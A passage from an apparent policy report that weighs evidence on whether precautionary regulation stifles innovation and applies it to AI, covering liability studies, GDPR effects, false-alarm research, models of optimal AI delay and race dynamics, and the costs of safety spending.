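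The rest of the objection consists of four claims that people often fail to separate: rules deter invention, rules benefit established firms, delay leads to deaths and lost income, and foreign rivals overtake a cautious country. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Whether rules deter invention

One of the largest falls in invention that economists have measured followed a wave of lawsuits. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials and had the money to pay. Large suppliers of polymers and silicone began to withdraw from the whole implant market because implants brought them little revenue and high legal risk.

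Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patents by American firms also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, whereas a general loss of confidence in implants would have hurt foreign firms as well. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer product failures.

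This is strong evidence that legal risk can stop invention, but it also poses a problem for the innovation principle. The damage to invention came from lawsuits after people had been hurt, and no regulator had demanded proof of safety. ITIF lists liability law among the safeguards that usually make regulation unnecessary. AI could have the same problem, because a few large companies supply models to thousands of small firms. If courts held the suppliers responsible for what those firms did, the suppliers might stop serving the riskiest fields, such as medicine.

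Other studies suggest that liability can encourage innovation, probably because anyone who has to pay for injuries will want safer products. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, and Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that medical-device patents fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability. Liability can also affect what firms invent. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over a type of device reduced launches of new devices of that type, but didn't reduce firms' patenting and apparently led them to develop safer devices.

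French labour law had a similar mixture of effects. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, so a firm with 48 or 49 has a reason not to grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found an unusually low share of innovative firms just below the threshold. When export markets grew, those firms also increased their innovation less than other firms. Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

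All of the loss was in incremental patents. The rules didn't reduce radical inventions, because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to take it well past 50 employees. The rules also shifted invention towards saving labour. The 5.7% figure doesn't carry over to AI, because these rules don't concern the safety of a technology and the figure depends on the model. The finding about thresholds is more useful, because California's and New York's AI laws apply only to large developers. This spares small firms but gives a growing one some reason to stay just below the threshold.

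The best evidence that precaution stifles innovation concerns approval before sale, which is what putting the burden of proof on developers usually means in practice. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its rules for some established types of medical device but not for others. Inventors produced more and better technologies for the deregulated types, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe injuries and other serious adverse events did not increase. They declined for mature technologies and where liability was higher, perhaps because liability and standards for products already on the market replaced the earlier review. For devices that doctors have used for years, some of the FDA's caution seems to have slowed innovation and raised prices without making patients safer. The most capable AI models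 are a different case, since each new one can do things that no earlier model could.

### Evidence from European rules and AI laws

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is the closest precedent for a broad law on digital technology. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. Their estimates leave out the value of the privacy that users gained, so they don't measure the law's net effect.

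The pattern in investment is less clear. According to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, American investors' monthly deals in American start-ups rose from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the law took effect, while their deals in EU start-ups fell from about 80 to 50. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also found that American investors became less likely to lead a deal or to invest alone. But European investors made fewer deals on both sides of the Atlantic, so the burden on EU start-ups may not have been the only cause.

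Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, looked for a wider effect in three packages of EU rules and did not find that they had suppressed innovation. Companies and governments in the EU spend a smaller share of income on research and development than those in the United States, but Tomić and Dragičević attribute only about 2% of that gap to regulation. Other likely causes are America's deeper capital markets and immigration. Both results can be true, because a law can wipe out many small apps and still have little effect on a continent's total research spending.

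There is little evidence on how AI laws themselves affect innovation. After the EU announced its AI Act, most data sources showed no lasting, statistically significant change in approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings or venture funding for AI health companies. That is mildly reassuring, but an announcement costs a firm much less than compliance does. Opponents of AI laws often rely on forecasts. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The projection was made before the law was due to take effect, so it isn't evidence of the law's actual effects.

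Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* accepts that there is some evidence that precaution stifles innovation, but finds stronger evidence that unclear rules do. This fits the implant case, where suppliers left because they couldn't predict what courts would make them pay. If Brookings is right, a government that wants both safety and innovation should say early and exactly what would make it restrict a model, because a vague promise to be cautious could deter investment without making anyone safer.

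### Whether established firms gain

Compliance usually has a fixed cost, such as a legal department, which a large firm can spread over more sales. In 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed an AI bill as "especially onerous" for small firms without big compliance departments, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*.

There is decent evidence for this claim. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for technology such as advertising and tracking tools. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in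 advertising. Rogers's results also support the claim, because smaller and less experienced firms gained most from deregulation.

This concern carries less weight for the riskiest AI systems, since only a few companies can afford to build them. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law requiring outside audits from 2028, after opposing similar laws elsewhere. Engine, which advocates for start-ups, objects that such laws also affect the small firms that build on the largest models. OpenAI may support the law because it expects competitors to be hurt more, or because one demanding state law is easier to comply with than many different ones. In either case, a government can reduce the burden on small firms by paying for tests and security tools that they can use for free.

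### How often alarms turn out to be false

The third premise implies that precaution will produce many false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tested this on 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation or needless scares. They classified only four as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist.

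| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators took no action | 11 |
| The critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting against the risk would have created another one | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner searched for complaints instead of drawing a random sample of precautionary measures, and a handful of books and articles supplied most of those complaints. Their result shows that many famous complaints were wrong, but it doesn't measure how often regulators are right, so people are mistaken when they quote it, as they sometimes do, as an error rate of 4 in 88, or under 5%. Even within the 88, there could be as many as 36 false alarms if all the unsettled risks turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on every one.

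Critics have objected more to how the cases were classified than to how they were chosen. Commenting on an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that it classified highly uncertain risks as real on weak grounds, such as an ambiguous statistical association or the lack of a known safe dose. He argues that this method could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Genetically modified crops show why the classification matters. The table lists them as unsettled, while ITIF describes a nearly unanimous scientific consensus that they are safe.

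*The perils of precaution*, by the British advocacy group Scientific Alliance, argues that the definition of a false alarm is too narrow. The definition excludes the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, because no government withdrew the vaccine. Yet fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, so the alarm did harm without any regulation. An exaggerated warning about AI could do the same, for instance by putting patients off a useful diagnostic tool.

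False alarms are hard to observe. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the agency's first volume of case studies, Maynard points out that companies may wrongly abandon many drugs after a worrying laboratory result. Nobody then takes those drugs, so nobody finds out that they were safe. The victims of missed dangers can be counted, so comparing the two kinds of mistake will tend to favour precaution.

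Only two of the four false alarms involved a restriction on a product. The United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and was slow to allow food irradiation. In the other two, the government spent money on protection. It had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned, and in 1976 it tried to vaccinate everyone against swine flu.

President Ford's flu vaccination programme shows that preparedness can do harm. Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the country after a new strain of flu, similar to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine, and some developed a rare nerve disease. The disease struck one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people, which implies a few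 hundred extra cases. Compensation and legal costs roughly doubled the programme's cost to the federal government.

One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long. Storing the vaccine would have kept the option open with almost no health risk, so funding faster distribution might have been the better precaution. Emergency plans for AI involve a similar choice between building a system that can shut services down quickly and actually shutting them down.

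### Models in which delay is costly

If AI could make people much richer or cure major diseases, delaying it would also delay those benefits. Jones examines this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) by asking when society should stop using AI. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk.

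One more year of AI adds growth of *g* but risks everything with probability *δ*. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should continue as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*

and stop when the two sides are equal. With these numbers, that happens when *v* reaches 10. Jones puts it at about 6 today, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra consumption adds less to a comfortable life while death would cost them more. The stopping date depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

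| Welfare gained from each further doubling of consumption | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as from the last doubling | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| A quarter as much | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

Someone in the first row would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while someone in the third would stop after little more than two years. They agree about the growth and the danger, so even with perfect forecasts of AI they would still disagree widely about how much risk to accept. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI reduces deaths from disease, because extra years of life do not lose value in the same way that extra income does as people get richer.

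Nick Bostrom took this point much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will die unless medicine improves enormously. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to 1,400, the average if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy young adult. Someone who wants only to maximise expected years of life should then accept up to a 97% risk of catastrophe, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives about 40 expected years.

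That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom's models often favour some delay, however. Roughly 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them, a year's delay gives each person, on average, about a 0.75% chance of dying before they could have the long life. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least about 0.7 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research before development resumed lowered the risk by 35 points or more, about 50 times as much. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would have to lower the 10% risk by only about 0.08 points. So even on premises that weigh heavily against delay, a short pause is easy to justify if research makes any progress during it.

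In many cases, Bostrom prefers to develop the technology fast and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. Gan found an early pause better in most of the cases he considered. The choice depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems and whether a finished system is safe to keep in a laboratory.

Bostrom counts only people alive now. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom can thus support great haste or almost unlimited patience, depending on whose lives he counts. A government that cares mainly about its living citizens, and somewhat about their grandchildren, will take a position between the two.

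Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that slow progress can itself be dangerous. Suppose humanity stays at a level of technology with a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37%, and over longer periods that chance falls towards zero. If some later technology would remove the danger, reaching it sooner means fewer years at risk. Richer societies also have more reason to pay for safety, for the same reason that *v* rises in Jones's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect that, with good policy, risk will rise with technology and later fall, and that faster progress will make it fall sooner.

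They acknowledge two exceptions, and both seem relevant to AI. Policy may fail to keep up with the danger, or faster progress may itself add to the total risk. If safety research needs time as well as money, a society that develops AI twice as fast has half as long to learn how to control it. Their argument is a good reason not to stop technology permanently, but a much weaker reason not to delay it by months or a few years, since at 0.1% a year the delay itself adds very little risk.

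### Rivals who do not wait

If one developer or country slows down, another may take its place. The implant study offers some support for this, since American inventors lost ground to foreign ones after a shock that hit only the United States. The comparison between Europe and the United States offers little support if regulation explains only 2% of the gap in research. Neither case involved a technology race in which a lead of a few months might be decisive.

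Suppose the careful leader in such a race has a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the leader wins and 20% if its rival does, or 11% overall. By waiting six months for more safety research, the leader could cut the 10% risk to 6%, but the rival would become more likely to win. The delay still reduces the overall risk if the rival's chance of winning stays below about 36%. A leader two years ahead could easily wait six months and keep the rival below that threshold, but one only two months ahead probably couldn't.

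If both sides agree to wait and the rival's chance of winning stays at 10%, the total risk falls to 7.4%. Each side has to believe that the other is waiting, so an agreement needs the kind of pacing tools that researchers at AI companies have asked governments to support.

Sharing safety research helps even without an agreement. Suppose the leader publishes its safety methods, which lowers the rival's risk from 20% to 12%. A rival's victory is then less dangerous, so the six-month delay reduces the total risk unless the rival's chance of winning rises above 70%. Some methods would also help the rival build a more capable system, so the leader should first share those that mainly help with testing and containment.

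*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models developers who can save time by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger increases when developers know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to neglect safety. A developer may therefore do well to publish how it keeps its models under control, but not how capable they are.

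These calculations treat a victory by either side as equally good, apart from the risk of catastrophe. A government that fears what a rival state would do with a successful superintelligence will accept less delay, though it cannot work out how much less from a model of accidents. But the same government has good reason to spend heavily on data security. If the rival copies the weights, the lead disappears, so security protects the time that a careful leader could use for safety research.

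### How far the objection reaches spending

The policies that ITIF criticises are bans, requirements for permission, and unnecessarily strict rules. Public funding for safety research is none of these. The administration's AI Action Plan criticises red tape, but it also recommends research into understanding and controlling AI systems, tests for national security risks, better cybersecurity, and preparation for AI incidents. Officials who reject almost any restriction can thus support safety research, data security and preparedness.

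Spending still has costs, and some fall on innovation because taxes discourage work and investment. For decades, the White House budget office told agencies to count 25 cents of such damage for each dollar raised. On that basis, spending the corrected lower bound of $34 billion a year on AI safety would cost about $42 billion a year. The extra cost is a reason to want somewhat better results from the money, but it hardly changes the decision, because nobody knows how effective the research is to within a factor of ten.

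Talent could be scarcer than money. Austan Goolsbee, in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), found that much of the extra US government research spending went into higher pay, because the number of scientists grows slowly. He thought earlier studies overstated the effect of such spending by as much as 30 to 50%. A sudden increase in safety budgets would probably raise AI researchers' pay in the same way. It would also draw some researchers from capability research and some from other useful fields, such as medicine. Training more people avoids part of this problem, but it takes years.

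Safety research also takes computing power from customers, although in Gan's cheaper plan they lose only about 0.4% of the value of five years of services. That loss and the delays from tight security are moderate, and a company can reverse most of them within months if the danger turns out to be small.

Safety spending can also allow more innovation. In Jones's model, if each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the last and AI carries a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop using it after 4.5 years. If research cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, society should continue for 11 years, by which time consumption would have tripled. The total risk would rise slightly, from 4.4% to 5.3%, because society would accept more years of risk to get richer. For anyone whose main worry is losing the benefits of AI, this is a strong argument for funding the research.

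The objection applies again when spending comes with an obligation. If developers have to wait for test results, the tests delay good models as well as bad ones, and evidence on medical devices suggests that such delays can cost a lot. In the worked example, the test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. Lowering that rate to 1% would reduce needless delays from 98 to about 10 per 1,000 models, so critics of regulation also have a reason to fund better tests.
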